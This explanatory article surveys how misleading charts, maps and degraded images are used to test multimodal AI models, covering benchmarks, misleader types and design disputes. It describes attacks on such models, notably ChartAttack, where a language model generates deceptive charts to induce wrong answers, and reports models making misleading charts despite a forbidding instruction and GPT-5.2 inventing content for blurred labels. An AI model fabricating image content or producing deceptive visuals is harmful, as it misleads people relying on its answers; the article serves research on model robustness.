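# Misleading Charts, Maps and Images as Tests of Multimodal AI Models

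## What a misleading image is and what ordinary accuracy tests measure

A misleading image is a picture that leads its reader to a false conclusion. Most research concerns charts whose numbers are correct but whose design gives the wrong impression of them. For example, a bar chart can make a small difference look large if its vertical axis starts far above zero. Statisticians and designers have written for decades about how such charts mislead people. Researchers now test whether they also mislead multimodal models, which are AI models that take images as well as text and answer in text. (Papers also call them multimodal large language models, or MLLMs, and vision-language models, or VLMs.) People use these models to summarise charts, support business decisions and describe charts to readers with impaired sight, so a model's mistake can reach someone who never looks at the picture.

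### From picture to answer

In *From Pixels to Prompts*, Vo (2026) divides a typical multimodal model into a visual encoder, a language model and a mechanism that connects them. The encoder cuts the image into small square patches, often 16 pixels on a side, and turns each patch into a vector, which is a list of numbers. It then adjusts each vector based on the others, so the vector for the top of a bar can also carry information about the axis beside it. The language model receives these vectors, called visual tokens, along with the question, which is split into words and word fragments. It writes its answer one fragment at a time, computing at each step a probability for every possible next fragment given the image, the question and the answer so far.

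This process loses detail. *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that the encoder in Gemma 3, an open model from Google, divides an image of 896 by 896 pixels into 4,096 patches, then averages neighbouring patches to produce 256 visual tokens. Each token therefore represents a square of 56 by 56 pixels, which may hold several axis labels on a crowded chart. Alibaba's Qwen3-VL has the same three parts but compresses images less, according to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025). A small network merges each two-by-two block of visual features into one token, and the number of tokens grows with the size of the image.

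The model never receives the data table behind a chart, so it has to recover the numbers from printed labels or from the heights and positions of marks. It also uses what its language model learned in training, and the finished answer doesn't show whether a given word came from the picture or from training.

### How ChartQA scores an answer

Chart question answering means answering ordinary-language questions about a chart. Early systems picked their answers from a fixed list. *Multimodal Information Fusion for Chart Understanding* (Yi, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a system trained only on charts about apples and oranges, which could not answer "banana". Today's models write free text, so they don't have this limit.

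*ChartQA* (Masry, Do and colleagues, 2022) became the standard benchmark, a fixed set of questions with known answers, for answering questions about charts. The team collected 20,882 bar, line and pie charts from the statistics site Statista, the Pew Research Center, Our World in Data and the OECD. Crowdworkers wrote 9,608 questions, and a language model generated another 23,111 from written summaries of the charts. Answering one sample question requires finding the peak value of an orange line (87). Answering another requires comparing the gap between two lines at every year to find when opinions about Brazil's economy diverged most (2015). The team examined 300 of the human-written questions and found that about three quarters needed at least two logical or arithmetic operations.

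The scoring rule has two halves. A number counts as correct if it lies within 5% of the reference answer, and any other answer has to match exactly. In the notation of *Structure-Token Evidence-Anchored Reasoning for Scientific Chart Understanding* (2026), a numerical answer $\hat{y}$ is correct when

$$\frac{|y - \hat{y}|}{|y|} \le 0.05,$$

where $y$ is the reference answer (a tiny constant replaces $|y|$ if the reference is zero). The benchmark score, known as relaxed accuracy, is the share of questions that pass. Masry and colleagues allowed the margin because their systems first extracted a data table from the image and made small errors in doing so. Later benchmarks kept it, and *ChartAgent* (2025) defends it as a fair allowance for the difficulty of reading values off a drawing.

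This allowance is generous. It also applies to years, so 1995 and 2008 count as the same answer, as *EvoChart* (2024) points out. *Do MLLMs Really Understand the Charts?* (2025) measured how closely people estimate values on charts without printed numbers, and set its own margin at 2% because their estimates stayed within that range.

In 2022, the best system that Masry and colleagues tested answered about 52% of ChartQA's test questions correctly without access to the data tables. By 2025, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 90.5%, and several competing models scored nearly as high. The benchmark had saturated, meaning that scores were too close to the top to show much difference between strong models. Masry, Islam and colleagues (2025), in *ChartQAPro*, doubted that the task was solved. Most ChartQA charts come from a few similar-looking sources and print their values directly on the bars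 and lines, so a model can often answer by reading text and doing a little arithmetic.

Their replacement, ChartQAPro, has 1,341 charts from 99 sources, including infographics and dashboards, and 1,948 questions, some of them hypothetical and some impossible to answer from the chart. It keeps the 5% margin for most numbers but requires an exact match for years, and it gives partial credit for text that nearly matches. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score fell to 55.8%, while people scored 85.0%. Models have since made up much of that drop, and *Chartography* (Garre, Mutty and colleagues, 2026) reports a top score of 72% on ChartQAPro in July 2026. The paper, from the data company Surge AI, also introduces a harder test built from charts that engineers, doctors and traders use. The best model scored 45.0% on it, partly because the test includes only questions that at least one leading model failed.

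These benchmarks, even those with harder charts, all measure clean accuracy, which is the share of questions a model answers correctly on images not designed to mislead. The unanswerable questions in ChartQAPro come closest to testing caution. On these, GPT-4o scored slightly higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet (50.1% against 48.0%), though it scored much lower on the ordinary questions (39.7% against 57.6%).

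### What counts as a misleader

A misleader is a decision in building a visualization, such as a chart or map, "that can lead to conclusions not supported by the data". This is the usual definition, which comes from CALVI, a test for human readers, and is quoted in *Disentangling Visual and Factual Correctness in LVLMs' Visualization Literacy* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026). *Protecting multimodal large language models against misleading visualizations* (Tonglet, Tuytelaars and colleagues, 2026) reports that recent catalogues list more than 70 types.

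They illustrate the idea with home sales of 15,509 in 2015 and 16,303 in 2016, a rise of about 5%. On a bar chart whose axis starts at zero, the two bars are almost the same height. If the axis starts at 15,000, the second bar is about 2.6 times as tall as the first. Every number in both charts is accurate, and a reader can find the 2016 sales figure from either one. But a reader judging whether sales rose "a little" or "a lot" is more likely to be misled by the second chart. ChartQA's margin is too wide to catch a model that gives the 2015 figure for 2016, because that answer is off by only 4.9% and would score as correct.

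The definition covers images that mislead because of their design, whether or not anyone intended them to, so it includes careless default settings in plotting software as well as deliberate distortion. *Surfacing Visualization Mirages* (2020) proposes a wider term, "visualization mirage", for any chart whose message is not supported on closer examination of the chart, the data or the analysis. Records missing from the data can produce a mirage even if the chart is drawn correctly.

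The test designs now used on models come from older research on people. *Chart Deception in Vision–Language Models* (Mahbub, Islam and colleagues, 2026) traces concern about misleading charts to the 1950s and Darrell Huff's *How to Lie with Statistics*. Edward Tufte's writing on statistical graphics followed in the 1980s, and Mark Monmonier's *How to Lie with Maps*, which *Why Change My Design* (2023) cites, approached the same problem from cartography. Experimenters later measured the effect, often by showing people a faithful or a misleading chart of the same data and comparing their answers. CALVI, which *Adaptive Assessment of Visualization Literacy* (2023) describes in detail, has 45 "trick" questions covering 11 ways a chart can mislead and 9 types of chart. Each person answers 15 of them mixed with 15 questions on well-made charts, because people see both kinds together in daily life.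 Tonglet and colleagues collected figures showing that average human accuracy was 80% on CALVI's sound charts and 39% on its misleading ones, and that it fell from 89% to 49% on a similar test called CHARTOM. They then gave both tests to models, together with four pairs of charts from a 2020 experiment in which people had answered on a rating scale. Mahbub and colleagues drew their own pairs but followed the method of such experiments.

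### Four kinds of bad input

Misleaders are one of several ways an image can lead to a wrong answer. The differences matter because a good response to one would be a bad response to another.

The home-sales chart shows true data in a misleading design. A careful reader can still find what they need in the chart to reach the right answer, which is the one the data support. Mahbub and colleagues limit their benchmark to this kind of misleading chart. It has 800 pairs of charts, and the charts in each pair show the same data but differ by one deceptive change.

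A false or forged image misstates the facts. Lee and colleagues drew a bubble chart of the planets, with bubble size representing diameter, and deliberately swapped the values for Mars and Jupiter. The chart's design is sound, but a model that reads it properly will answer that Mars is larger than Jupiter, which is false. Whether that answer counts as correct depends on whether the person asking wanted to know about the chart or the solar system, and the test's designers have to decide this before they can score any answers. Researchers often call such images counterfactual when they are altered for an experiment.

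Degraded images have lost information through blur, noise, fading or a bad scan, usually without anyone intending to deceive. Moured, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *CHAOS*, degraded ChartQA charts in ten such ways and set the severity levels by what 42 people could still read. The accuracy of Qwen2.5-VL, a 7-billion-parameter model, fell from 87.8% on the clean charts to 85.5% at the mildest level and 49.9% at the harshest, where at least one person could still answer. When the missing detail cannot be recovered, the correct response is that the image is unreadable at that point. Oamen, Osei and colleagues (2026), in *How Do VLMs Behave When Blind or Misled?*, blurred the label "Academic Funding" on a chart and asked GPT-5.2 about it. The model answered "Customer Support", a category that was not on the chart.

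An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an image's pixels, computed to make a model answer wrongly. An attacker might take a chart that correctly shows rising sales and calculate, for each pixel, which slight shift in colour makes the answer "falling" more probable. The chart could look the same to a person. Random noise of the same strength would usually affect the answer far less, because the attacker chooses the changes to suit the model. Adversarial perturbations also differ in this way from misleaders, which exploit reading habits that people have and models may share.

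### Why one accuracy figure is not enough

Suppose two models each answer half the questions about a set of misleading charts correctly. On faithful charts of the same data, the first model gets 90% right and the second gets 50%. The misleading designs lower the first model's accuracy by 40 points. The second model reads charts poorly whatever their design, so its errors are not evidence that the misleading designs affected it. Scores on the misleading charts alone would not show this difference. Mahbub and colleagues treat this as the main difficulty in the field, since models already make many mistakes on ordinary charts.

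Comparing the score with a ChartQA result does not solve the problem, because the two sets of charts differ in subject, difficulty and type of question as well as in honesty. Tonglet and colleagues tested 19 models released in 2023 and 2024, and the two that did best on CALVI's misleading charts came second and third from the bottom on ChartQA. The exact order is unreliable, since with only 45 questions and an average accuracy of 24%, chance alone can move a model's score by six points or more. Still, the result gives no reason to expect that a model that does better on ordinary tests will also resist deception. Oamen and colleagues found a similar gap with unreadable labels. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were almost level at describing intact scientific figures (91.6 and 90.2 out of 100), but when parts of the figures were blurred, GPT-5.2 invented content for those parts in 96% of cases, while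 Gemini expressed uncertainty in 71%.

Right answers are also ambiguous, because a model can reach them by luck or from memory. Random guessing would score 25.6% on the full set of misleading charts that Tonglet and colleagues used, many of which come with multiple-choice questions. Lee and colleagues observe that if a bar chart shows that China has more people than South Korea, a model can answer "China" without using the chart at all. On a misleading chart about a well-known fact, a model that answered from memory would seem to have resisted the deception.

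Robustness to deception is better measured by how much a model's answers worsen when a misleading image replaces a faithful one of the same data. However, a model that ignores both images and answers from memory would seem perfectly robust, because its answers would not change.

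## How misleading charts are built

A test designer has to know exactly what each misleader alters in order to replace a faithful chart with a misleading one and change nothing else. *Unmasking Deceptive Visuals* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2025) sorts 21 misleaders into four groups, by whether they alter a chart's scales, visual encoding, data or annotations. The visual encoding is the rule that turns numbers into visible features such as length, area or colour. Annotations are the titles, legends and labels.

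### Changes to the scale

A truncated axis, like the one in the home-sales example, starts above zero or skips a range of values in the middle. This cuts the same length off every bar, so shorter bars lose a larger share of their height and the differences look too large. The numbers beside the axis still show where it starts.

Edward Tufte's lie factor measures this kind of exaggeration:

$$\text{lie factor} = \frac{\text{size of the effect shown in the graphic}}{\text{size of the effect in the data}}$$

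The lie factor is the percentage change a chart shows divided by the percentage change in the data, so a faithful chart has a lie factor of 1. Home sales rose from 15,509 to 16,303, or 5.1%. If the axis of a bar chart starts at 15,000, the bars are 509 and 1,303 units tall, so the second bar is 156% taller than the first. The lie factor is 156 divided by 5.1, or about 30.

The rise of 794 appears in both percentages and cancels out. For two bars on an axis that starts at $b$, where $x_1$ is the first value, this leaves

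$$\text{lie factor} = \frac{x_1}{x_1 - b}.$$

The exaggeration therefore grows as the start of the axis approaches the first bar's value. Starting the home-sales axis at 10,000 would give a lie factor of only 2.8. Correll, Bertini and Franconeri (2019), in *Truncating the Y-Axis*, reproduce a Fox News chart of a tax increase. Its second bar is six times as tall as its first, but the second rate is only 1.13 times the first, which gives a lie factor of about 38.

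An inverted axis runs in the opposite direction from the one readers expect, usually with values that increase from top to bottom. A rising quantity then appears as a falling line. Tonglet and colleagues include a real chart of gun deaths in Florida with such an axis. The lie factor doesn't detect the inversion, because the line can move by the right amount in the wrong direction, but the order of the numbers along the axis reveals it.

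A dual-axis chart plots two series against different scales, one on each side. Readers tend to compare the heights of the two lines or see meaning in where they cross, but both depend on the scales the designer chose. The lines can also seem to rise and fall together when the quantities have little to do with each other. Another real chart in the same collection shows abortions and cancer screenings on separate axes, and the question is whether there were more abortions than screenings in 2011. To answer it from the lines, a reader has to match each line to its own axis and read off both values.

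An axis with uneven tick intervals has evenly spaced marks whose values rise by unequal amounts. If the marks read 20, 30 and 50, a rise from 30 to 50 takes up the same space as a rise from 20 to 30, so growth in the upper half looks half as fast as it was. A logarithmic scale has a similar effect but follows a consistent rule in which equal distances represent equal ratios, so the step from 10 to 100 is as long as the step from 100 to 1,000. This suits quantities that grow exponentially, but it makes large differences in other data look small. Readers can detect the distortion in both cases by checking the printed tick values.

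Stretching a line chart upwards makes its slopes steeper, and stretching it sideways flattens them. The data, ticks and labels stay the same, so readers can avoid being misled only by reading the values at both ends of the line. An axis with too wide a range also flattens a trend. Correll and colleagues cite a chart, tweeted by the magazine *National Review*, that hid a warming climate by starting its temperature axis at 0 degrees Fahrenheit.

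### Changes to the encoding

In a bubble chart, each circle's area should be proportional to the value it represents. Some charts make the radius proportional instead. Area grows with the square of the radius, so a value twice as large gets a circle with four times the area. The data show an increase of 100% and the picture shows one of 300%, which is a lie factor of 3. More generally, when one value is $k$ times another, scaling by radius gives a lie factor of

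$$\frac{k^2 - 1}{k - 1} = k + 1,$$

so the exaggeration grows with the true difference. A legend for bubble sizes, or values printed on the bubbles, lets a reader correct for it. Scaling by area isn't a complete cure, because people consistently underestimate values shown as areas. For this reason the list of misleaders that Tonglet and colleagues use includes area encoding even when the designer has done the arithmetic properly.

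Pictures of objects cause the same problem when a designer scales them by height and keeps their proportions. In *Debunking misleading graphs effectively*, Wijnker, Burger and colleagues (2026) showed Dutch vocational students a chart that compared the numbers of cats and dogs this way. One student's first reaction was "Wow", because the cat was so large. She then looked at the figures, 1.5 and 3.1, and decided the difference wasn't that big.

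A three-dimensional pie chart tilts the pie away from the viewer, so slices at the front take up more of the picture than equal slices at the back. Readers may then overestimate the front slices, even though the printed percentages remain accurate. On 3D bar charts, the depth effect can also pull the tops of the bars out of line with the axis, which makes values hard to read even for careful readers.

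The evidence that 3D charts mislead people is mixed. *Ten Simple Rules for Better Figures* (2014) says that pie charts and 3D charts are known to give a wrong impression of quantities. Wijnker and colleagues asked 130 current or recent vocational students to rate differences from "very small" to "very big". Truncated bars and oversized icons raised the ratings, but 3D pies did not. Their pies had only two slices, of roughly 25% and 75%, and the tilt of a 3D pie may matter more when slices are close in size.

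Researchers call it misrepresentation when the heights of a chart's bars don't match the printed values. Tonglet and colleagues show a chart of coronavirus cases and deaths in which the bars are not proportional to the numbers on them. A reader who estimates the death rate from the bars gets a different answer from one who divides the numbers. This mismatch reveals that the chart contains an error. The designers of a test know that the labels are right, but someone who sees such a chart in the news cannot tell from the image alone whether the bars or the labels are wrong.

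A line chart can also mislead when the data don't suit a line. According to *The Pictorial–Semantic–Task Framework for Understanding Graph Comprehension* (2026), people see a line as continuous and bars with gaps between them as separate items. A line joining France, Germany and Spain therefore suggests a trend, but the order of the countries is arbitrary, and changing it would change the line's shape. Readers can tell from the category names along the axis that there can be no trend across them. Mahbub and colleagues also test the reverse mistake, using separate bars for a quantity that changes gradually. Colours can also mislead when their shades are too similar or in no sensible order, which matters most on maps.

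### Changes to the data

Public criticism of charts mostly concerns designs like these. When the broadcaster CNBC posted a badly encoded chart on Twitter, nearly all of the thousands of replies were about its design, according to the Visualization Design Lab (2023). But a chart with sound scales and encoding can still mislead through what its maker left out or rearranged.

Cherry-picking means showing only part of the data, such as the points in a scatter plot that fit a trend. Readers assume the rest looks similar. The image often has no sign that data are missing, except perhaps an oddly narrow range of dates.

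Putting data in an unusual order can suggest a false trend. Chen and colleagues give the example of a chart from Georgia's state health department, which in 2020 drew five counties' COVID-19 cases as bars and sorted them from highest to lowest instead of by date. The chart falsely suggested that cases were falling, though readers could see from the labels under the bars that the dates were out of order.

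Missing normalisation means showing totals where the reader needs rates. Suppose a region of two million people has 2,000 cases of a disease and a region of 100,000 people has 500. A chart of case numbers makes the first region look four times as badly affected, but the risk to each person is five times as high in the second. A careful reader can notice the problem if the axis title is "cases" rather than "cases per 100,000 people", but still needs the populations to work out the risk. Choropleth maps, which shade each region by the value of a statistic, are especially prone to missing normalisation.

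Charts can also hide uncertainty. A forecast drawn as a single line, or a poll that puts one candidate at 51% and the other at 49% without a margin of error, encourages more confidence than the data support. A trend line through unrelated points has a similar effect, as Wikipedia's *Misleading graph* notes, though readers can still see how badly the line fits the points.

### Which charts still contain the answer

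Most changes to the scale leave the true values recoverable. On a truncated axis, the share of the axis that a bar covers, multiplied by the axis's range and added to its starting value, gives the bar's value. If the home-sales axis runs from 15,000 to 16,500, the bar for 2016 covers about 87% of it. Its value is then 15,000 plus 0.87 times 1,500, or 16,305, which is within two homes of the right figure. The same calculation works for an inverted axis, starting from the other end.

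One way to tell the designs apart is to imagine the chart as a table. The table removes the distortion caused by truncated axes, inverted axes, uneven ticks, stretched shapes and badly scaled bubbles, because those faults are in the drawing. A strange order can survive in the table, but the reader can sort the rows. The table still lacks any data the chart left out, such as the other years when years were cherry-picked, or the populations behind case counts. When a question depends on the missing information, the right answer is "cannot be inferred", which Tonglet and colleagues offer as an option in some of their multiple-choice questions.

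Whether a chart contains the answer also depends on the question and the labels. A chart that covers only 2015 to 2018 can show which of those four years was highest, but not whether they were typical of the decade. If a designer truncates an axis and deletes the numbers beside it, a reader can still rank the bars but can't tell how much they differ. A good test needs both charts that contain the answer and charts that don't, because a model that always answered "cannot be inferred" would be right about the cherry-picked chart but wrong about a truncated one with its labels intact.

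Many test designers avoid the problem by choosing only misleaders that leave the answer in place. For *ChartAttack*, Ortiz-Barajas, Tonglet and colleagues (2026) applied six criteria to a published catalogue of 74 misleaders. Among other things, a misleader had to leave the data and the correct answer unchanged, be common in real charts and be possible to produce in code. Thirteen passed, and merging three overlapping colour faults into one left eleven. Odd ordering was the only data-related misleader described above that remained. Tests built this way measure whether a model misreads a drawing, but not whether it notices that a chart lacks the information needed to answer.

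### The dispute over truncated axes

Designers disagree about whether a truncated axis is misleading. Darrell Huff thought that any chart of positive values should start at zero, because cutting the axis makes a small rise look dramatic even when the figures are correct. Later views collected by Correll and colleagues are less strict. Alberto Cairo, who wrote *How Charts Lie*, asks for a zero baseline when a chart shows values by height or length, but not necessarily for a line chart, which shows them by position and angle. Carl Bergstrom and Jevin West agree, arguing that only bars represent quantities by the amount of ink. Tufte advises that a chart of values over time should show the data and not waste space reaching down to zero.

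There are good reasons for this exception. Zero degrees Fahrenheit is arbitrary, and a climate shift of a few degrees matters a great deal. A small movement in a share price can be worth a lot of money. Factories use control charts to watch for departures from an expected value, so zero is irrelevant. In these cases an axis that starts at zero could hide what the reader needs to see, as it did in the *National Review* chart. The journalist Chad Skelton takes a middle position, arguing that most line charts should start at zero unless zero is arbitrary or a small but important change would otherwise disappear.

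Correll and colleagues then tested whether truncated axes mislead people less in line charts than in bar charts. They showed 40 people 48 simple charts each, with axes that started at 0, 25 or 50%, and asked them to rate on a five-point scale how different the values were or how quickly they changed. Starting the axis at 25% instead of zero raised the average rating by 0.36 points, and starting at 50% raised it further. They found no significant difference between bars and lines. With so few people, they could have missed a modest difference, but the result does not support the idea that line charts are immune.

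A second experiment, with 32 people, tested two visible warnings on bar charts: a break drawn through the axis and the bars, and bars that faded out at the bottom. Neither significantly reduced the effect. In a third experiment, 25 people had to type in the values of the first and last bars before rating how severe the change was. They judged the size of the change about equally well whether the axis started at 25% or 50%, but still rated it as more severe when the axis started at 50%. So people can read the numbers correctly and still be swayed by the picture.

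*Misleading graphs in context* (Driessen, Vos and colleagues, 2022) reached a more reassuring conclusion. The researchers told 247 American adults that a fictional bird in Denmark was either endangered or invasive, and showed them a line chart of its growing numbers with or without a truncated axis. The story changed people's opinion of the trend by 1.86 points on a five-point scale, while truncation changed it by only 0.25. People who saw the truncated chart also overestimated the increase by about nine percentage points more than the others did. Neither effect of truncation was statistically significant once the researchers added graph literacy, measured by a short test of chart-reading skill, to their analysis.

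That last step is weaker evidence than it seems. The analysis also allowed the effect of truncation to vary with graph literacy, so its main figure for truncation describes someone who scored zero on the literacy test, when the average score was about 1.7 out of 4. This makes the figure very imprecise, and the effect on the estimated increase could be anything from 7 points lower to 18 points higher. Even so, the average estimates were clearly higher for the truncated chart (28% to 29%) than for the full one (17% to 22%). The true increase was about 16%. Wijnker and colleagues, who tested truncated bars, found no sign that people with higher graph literacy were less misled. The finding that context matters more than the axis has stronger support.

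Truncating an axis exaggerates differences in line charts as well as bar charts, but this is a fault only if the reader needs to know how large the change is compared with the total. Correll and colleagues conclude that no starting point for an axis is neutral and reject a simple division of charts into honest and dishonest. A test of AI models can avoid much of the dispute by using bar charts and asking a question whose answer follows from the numbers. Mahbub and colleagues truncate axes only on bar charts, as do Ortiz-Barajas and colleagues.

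### From a data table to thousands of charts

Researchers usually make misleading charts with plotting software, such as the Python library Matplotlib. The software produces a chart from a data table and a list of settings, so a program can draw a faithful chart, then change one setting to draw a misleading version of the same data.

Ortiz-Barajas and colleagues use a program that inverts an axis by changing its direction from "bottom-to-top" to "top-to-bottom". To truncate an axis, it picks a share between 0.1 and 0.5 and raises the start of the axis until only that share of the shortest bar remains visible. By the lie factor formula, this exaggerates increases over the shortest bar by a factor of two to ten, which is mild compared with the home-sales chart. To flatten a trend, the program makes the axis range 1.9 to 3 times as wide. To create misrepresentation, it multiplies the height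 of each bar by a different factor, hides the axis, and leaves the true values printed on the chart.

This method can produce large collections. In *Is this chart lying to me?*, Tonglet, Zimny and colleagues (2026) generated 81,814 charts with Matplotlib from real data tables, mainly to train systems that detect misleaders. By comparison, they gathered and labelled 2,604 real-world visualizations.

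The data table also supplies the correct answers. Mahbub and colleagues took their tables from ChartQA and used a script to calculate the answer to each question. In one chart, the revenues of Manchester United and Liverpool FC differ by about 15%, which the script converts to the third of seven options for the size of a difference. The answer is the same for the faithful and the misleading chart because the script calculates it from the table. The plotting software could not produce some designs, so the team had to edit charts by hand to cut a piece out of the middle of an axis.

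Language models can add variety to hand-designed examples. Experts working with Chen and colleagues designed example charts and questions for each of 60 combinations of a misleader and a chart type. GPT-4o then rewrote the chart's code and data, changing the colours, category names and numbers, and wrote a new question to match. A separate GPT-4o module checked that the misleader was still present and returned failures with instructions for repair. Experts and twenty doctoral students then removed the faulty items, leaving 3,026 questions.

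Charts made this way are simpler than real misleading charts, which, as Mahbub and colleagues point out, often combine a distorted design with a slanted caption or story. Their benchmark leaves out such combinations to isolate the effect of the design. A program can also apply a misleader where it doesn't mislead the reader, such as by truncating the axis when the reader only needs to know which bar is tallest.

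### ChartAttack and AttackViz

Ortiz-Barajas and colleagues tested three multimodal models on faithful and misleading versions of the same charts. They took bar and line charts from PlotQA, an older collection based on sources such as World Bank data, and used fixed rules to apply eleven types of misleading design. Across 139,095 combinations of a question and a misleading chart, average accuracy fell from 63.4% on the faithful versions to 53.0% on the misleading ones. Truncated axes made almost no difference overall (63.5% on the faithful charts and 63.8% on the truncated ones), while 3D effects lowered accuracy by 32 percentage points.

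The team kept a case only if at least two of the three models answered correctly on the faithful chart and gave the same wrong answer on the misleading one. Of all the cases, 17.9% passed. The pass rate was 39.4% for cases with 3D effects and 5.2% for those with truncated axes. The cases that passed, together with charts from ChartQA and another collection, ChartX, form the AttackViz dataset of 18,200 instances. Each instance includes the misleader the program applied, how the program applied it, and the wrong answer that resulted. A later check of 17,300 of these wrong answers found 306 that were close enough to the correct answer to count as correct under the usual 5% margin.

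AttackViz is therefore a collection of hard cases. On its PlotQA portion, the three models that helped select the cases scored 84.3% on faithful charts and 13.2% on misleading ones. This gap results largely from how the team chose the cases, so it doesn't measure how much a misleader lowers accuracy on an average question.

ChartAttack uses a language model to make faithful charts misleading. The model receives a chart described in code, a question about it and the correct answer, usually with five similar examples from AttackViz. It must choose misleaders that suit the question, write the changes to the code, and predict the wrong answer a reader will give. The team used open models specialised in programming, with 14 and 33 billion parameters, and never gave them the chart as an image.

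The resulting charts lowered the accuracy of all 19 multimodal models the team tested, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Accuracy fell by an average of 17.2 percentage points on charts from PlotQA and 11.9 points on charts from the other two collections. The drop would probably be smaller on ordinary questions, because every question came from AttackViz and had already proved easy to corrupt. But the weakness is not limited to the three models used to select the questions, since none of them was among the 19.

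Most of the new mistakes differed from those the attacking model had planned. When a model answered a PlotQA question correctly on the faithful chart and incorrectly on the misleading one, it gave the planned wrong answer in 29.5% of cases. On ChartQA charts, the share was only 11.3%. The 3D effect cut accuracy on ChartQA charts by 55 points, but only 4.2% of answers moved from the correct value to the planned one. A chart that produces so many different errors has mainly become hard to read, so it is closer to a degraded image than to a deceptive one. An inverted axis produced more predictable errors. On PlotQA charts, it lowered accuracy by 19.4 points and produced the planned answer in 15.6% of cases.

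Using a model to design the attack also added little. In a comparison on one victim model, InternVL-3.5-14B, ChartAttack lowered accuracy by 25.3 points, while misleaders chosen at random from those that fitted the chart lowered it by 22.7. ChartAttack's advantage came mainly from truncated axes and badly chosen axis ranges, where the attacker has to decide how much to distort the axis. Inverted axes and 3D effects are either on or off, so both methods often produced identical charts. An attacking model makes it more convenient to mislead with charts and supplies a predicted wrong answer to aim for, but most of the effect comes from well-known tricks that any plotting program can perform.

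The models made misleading charts when asked, even after Ortiz-Barajas and colleagues added a standing instruction that forbade visual distortion and described the misleading examples as attacks to be ignored. The share of usable misleading charts stayed the same in three set-ups, at 98.8%, 90.1% and 72.7%. The researchers suggest that the examples outweighed a single instruction and that, without examples, the request looked like ordinary chart-making. The experiment covered only these fairly small open models, so it doesn't show whether the leading commercial models would refuse.

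The charts also misled people. Ortiz-Barajas and colleagues recruited 48 adults online and split them into two equal groups. Both groups first answered questions about 25 faithful charts and did about equally well. They then saw 30 more charts, which were faithful for one group and misleading for the other. The group with faithful charts answered 88.3% correctly, and the group with misleading charts answered 71.9% correctly. Each misleading design appeared in only one to five of these charts, so the experiment can't reliably rank the designs by how much they mislead.

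## How misleading maps are built, and how models read altered maps

Maps can mislead in most of the ways charts can, and in a few of their own. The designer of a bar chart chooses how wide the bars are, but a mapmaker has to draw regions of very unequal size, flatten a round planet and, on many statistical maps, show each region's number with a single colour. Mark Monmonier's *How to Lie with Maps* (1991) starts from the point that some distortion is unavoidable, since a readable map has to leave out most of what is there and adjust the rest to fit. The distortion becomes a problem when readers don't know about it, or when the mapmaker picks the version that suits an argument.

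### Projection and the size of regions

A projection is the rule that turns positions on the globe into positions on a flat map. The Mercator projection, which dates from 1569, keeps angles correct so that sailors can plot a constant compass bearing as a straight line. It sacrifices area to do this. On the globe, the circle of latitude at $\varphi$ degrees is only $\cos\varphi$ times as long as the equator. Mercator's map draws both equally wide, which stretches everything at that latitude sideways by $1/\cos\varphi$. To preserve shapes, it stretches the map from north to south by the same factor. Compared with a region on the equator, area therefore grows by

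$$\frac{1}{\cos^2\varphi}.$$

The Mercator world map enlarges areas by one over the square of the cosine of latitude. At 60 degrees, about the latitude of Oslo, the cosine is 0.5, so land looks four times too large. At 72 degrees, near the middle of Greenland, it looks more than ten times too large. Greenland therefore looks about as large as Africa, although Africa is about 14 times its size. Chen and colleagues use the Mercator map as an example of a familiar image that misleads people who have never heard of the distortion.

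A choropleth map's projection changes how much of the picture each colour fills, but not the colour of any region. High values in Canada and Russia can therefore look like high values across much of the world.

An equal-area projection corrects this, but large, sparsely populated regions still stand out most. Wyoming has about thirteen times as much land as New Jersey and about a sixteenth of its people. A map that colours each state by the winner of an election shows how much land each party carried, which readers can easily mistake for how many votes it won. One remedy is a cartogram, which resizes the regions. A simple kind draws every state as a hexagon of the same size.

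### One set of rates, two maps

Most choropleths sort their values into a few classes and give each class one shade. The mapmaker chooses where one class ends and the next begins, and this choice can change the map's message.

Suppose eight regions have disease rates of 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 40 cases per 100,000 people, and the map has two shades. The equal-interval method cuts the range from 2 to 40 in half, at 21. The equal-count method, also called the quantile method, assigns the same number of regions to each shade.

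| Method | Light regions | Dark regions |
|---|---|---|
| Equal intervals | 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 | 40 |
| Equal counts | 2, 3, 4, 5 | 6, 7, 8, 40 |

The first map shows one troubled region in a healthy country, while the second shows half the country in trouble. Both are accurate, but each hides differences between regions. The first gives the same shade to rates of 2 and 8, although one is four times the other. The second separates 5 from 6 but groups 6 with 40. A third method, natural breaks, groups the values to minimize the sum of their squared distances from their class averages. That sum is 28 if the break comes after 8 and about 824 if it comes after 5, so natural breaks would produce the first map.

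A reader can recover the height of a bar from a truncated axis, but cannot recover a region's exact rate from a map that groups rates into classes. In the second map, the legend shows only that each dark region has a rate between 6 and 40, so a reader cannot tell which region has the rate of 40.

### Colours and counts

Readers expect darker shades to mean higher values. A map that reverses this, with the palest shade for the highest class, gives a false impression at first glance, though the legend corrects it. Rainbow palettes can mislead because hues such as green, yellow and purple have no obvious order, and because readers see a sharp boundary where one hue changes to the next, even if the data change smoothly. A mapmaker can also assign shades to classes in no order, or choose shades so alike that readers can't match them to the legend.

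Without normalisation, a map of counts mostly shows where people live. Maps of burglaries and of dentists will look much the same, because the most populous regions are darkest on both.

Some of these devices do mislead people. *Toward AI-Friendly Cartography* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites experiments by the cartographer Jochen Schiewe in which readers relied heavily on lightness to find extreme values. Region size and the choice of classes also affected how accurately they read the maps.

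### What a change of design does to accuracy

The first tests of multimodal models on choropleths used well-made maps. *MAPWise* (Mukhopadhyay, Rajgaria and colleagues, 2024) has 3,000 questions about maps of the United States, India and China. *MapIQ* (Srivastava, Lei and colleagues, 2025) added cartograms and maps that show values by circle size. It also redrew some of its maps to test how robust the models' answers were.

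This experiment used 36 maps, 12 of each type, each changed in up to 15 ways. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Qwen2-VL, the best commercial and open models in the main test, were asked 684 questions. Many of the changes, such as larger labels or a moved legend, would not mislead anyone. Others rotated the map, removed its title or legend, or replaced the blue palette with one of several other hues. One reversed the colours so that lighter shades meant higher values.

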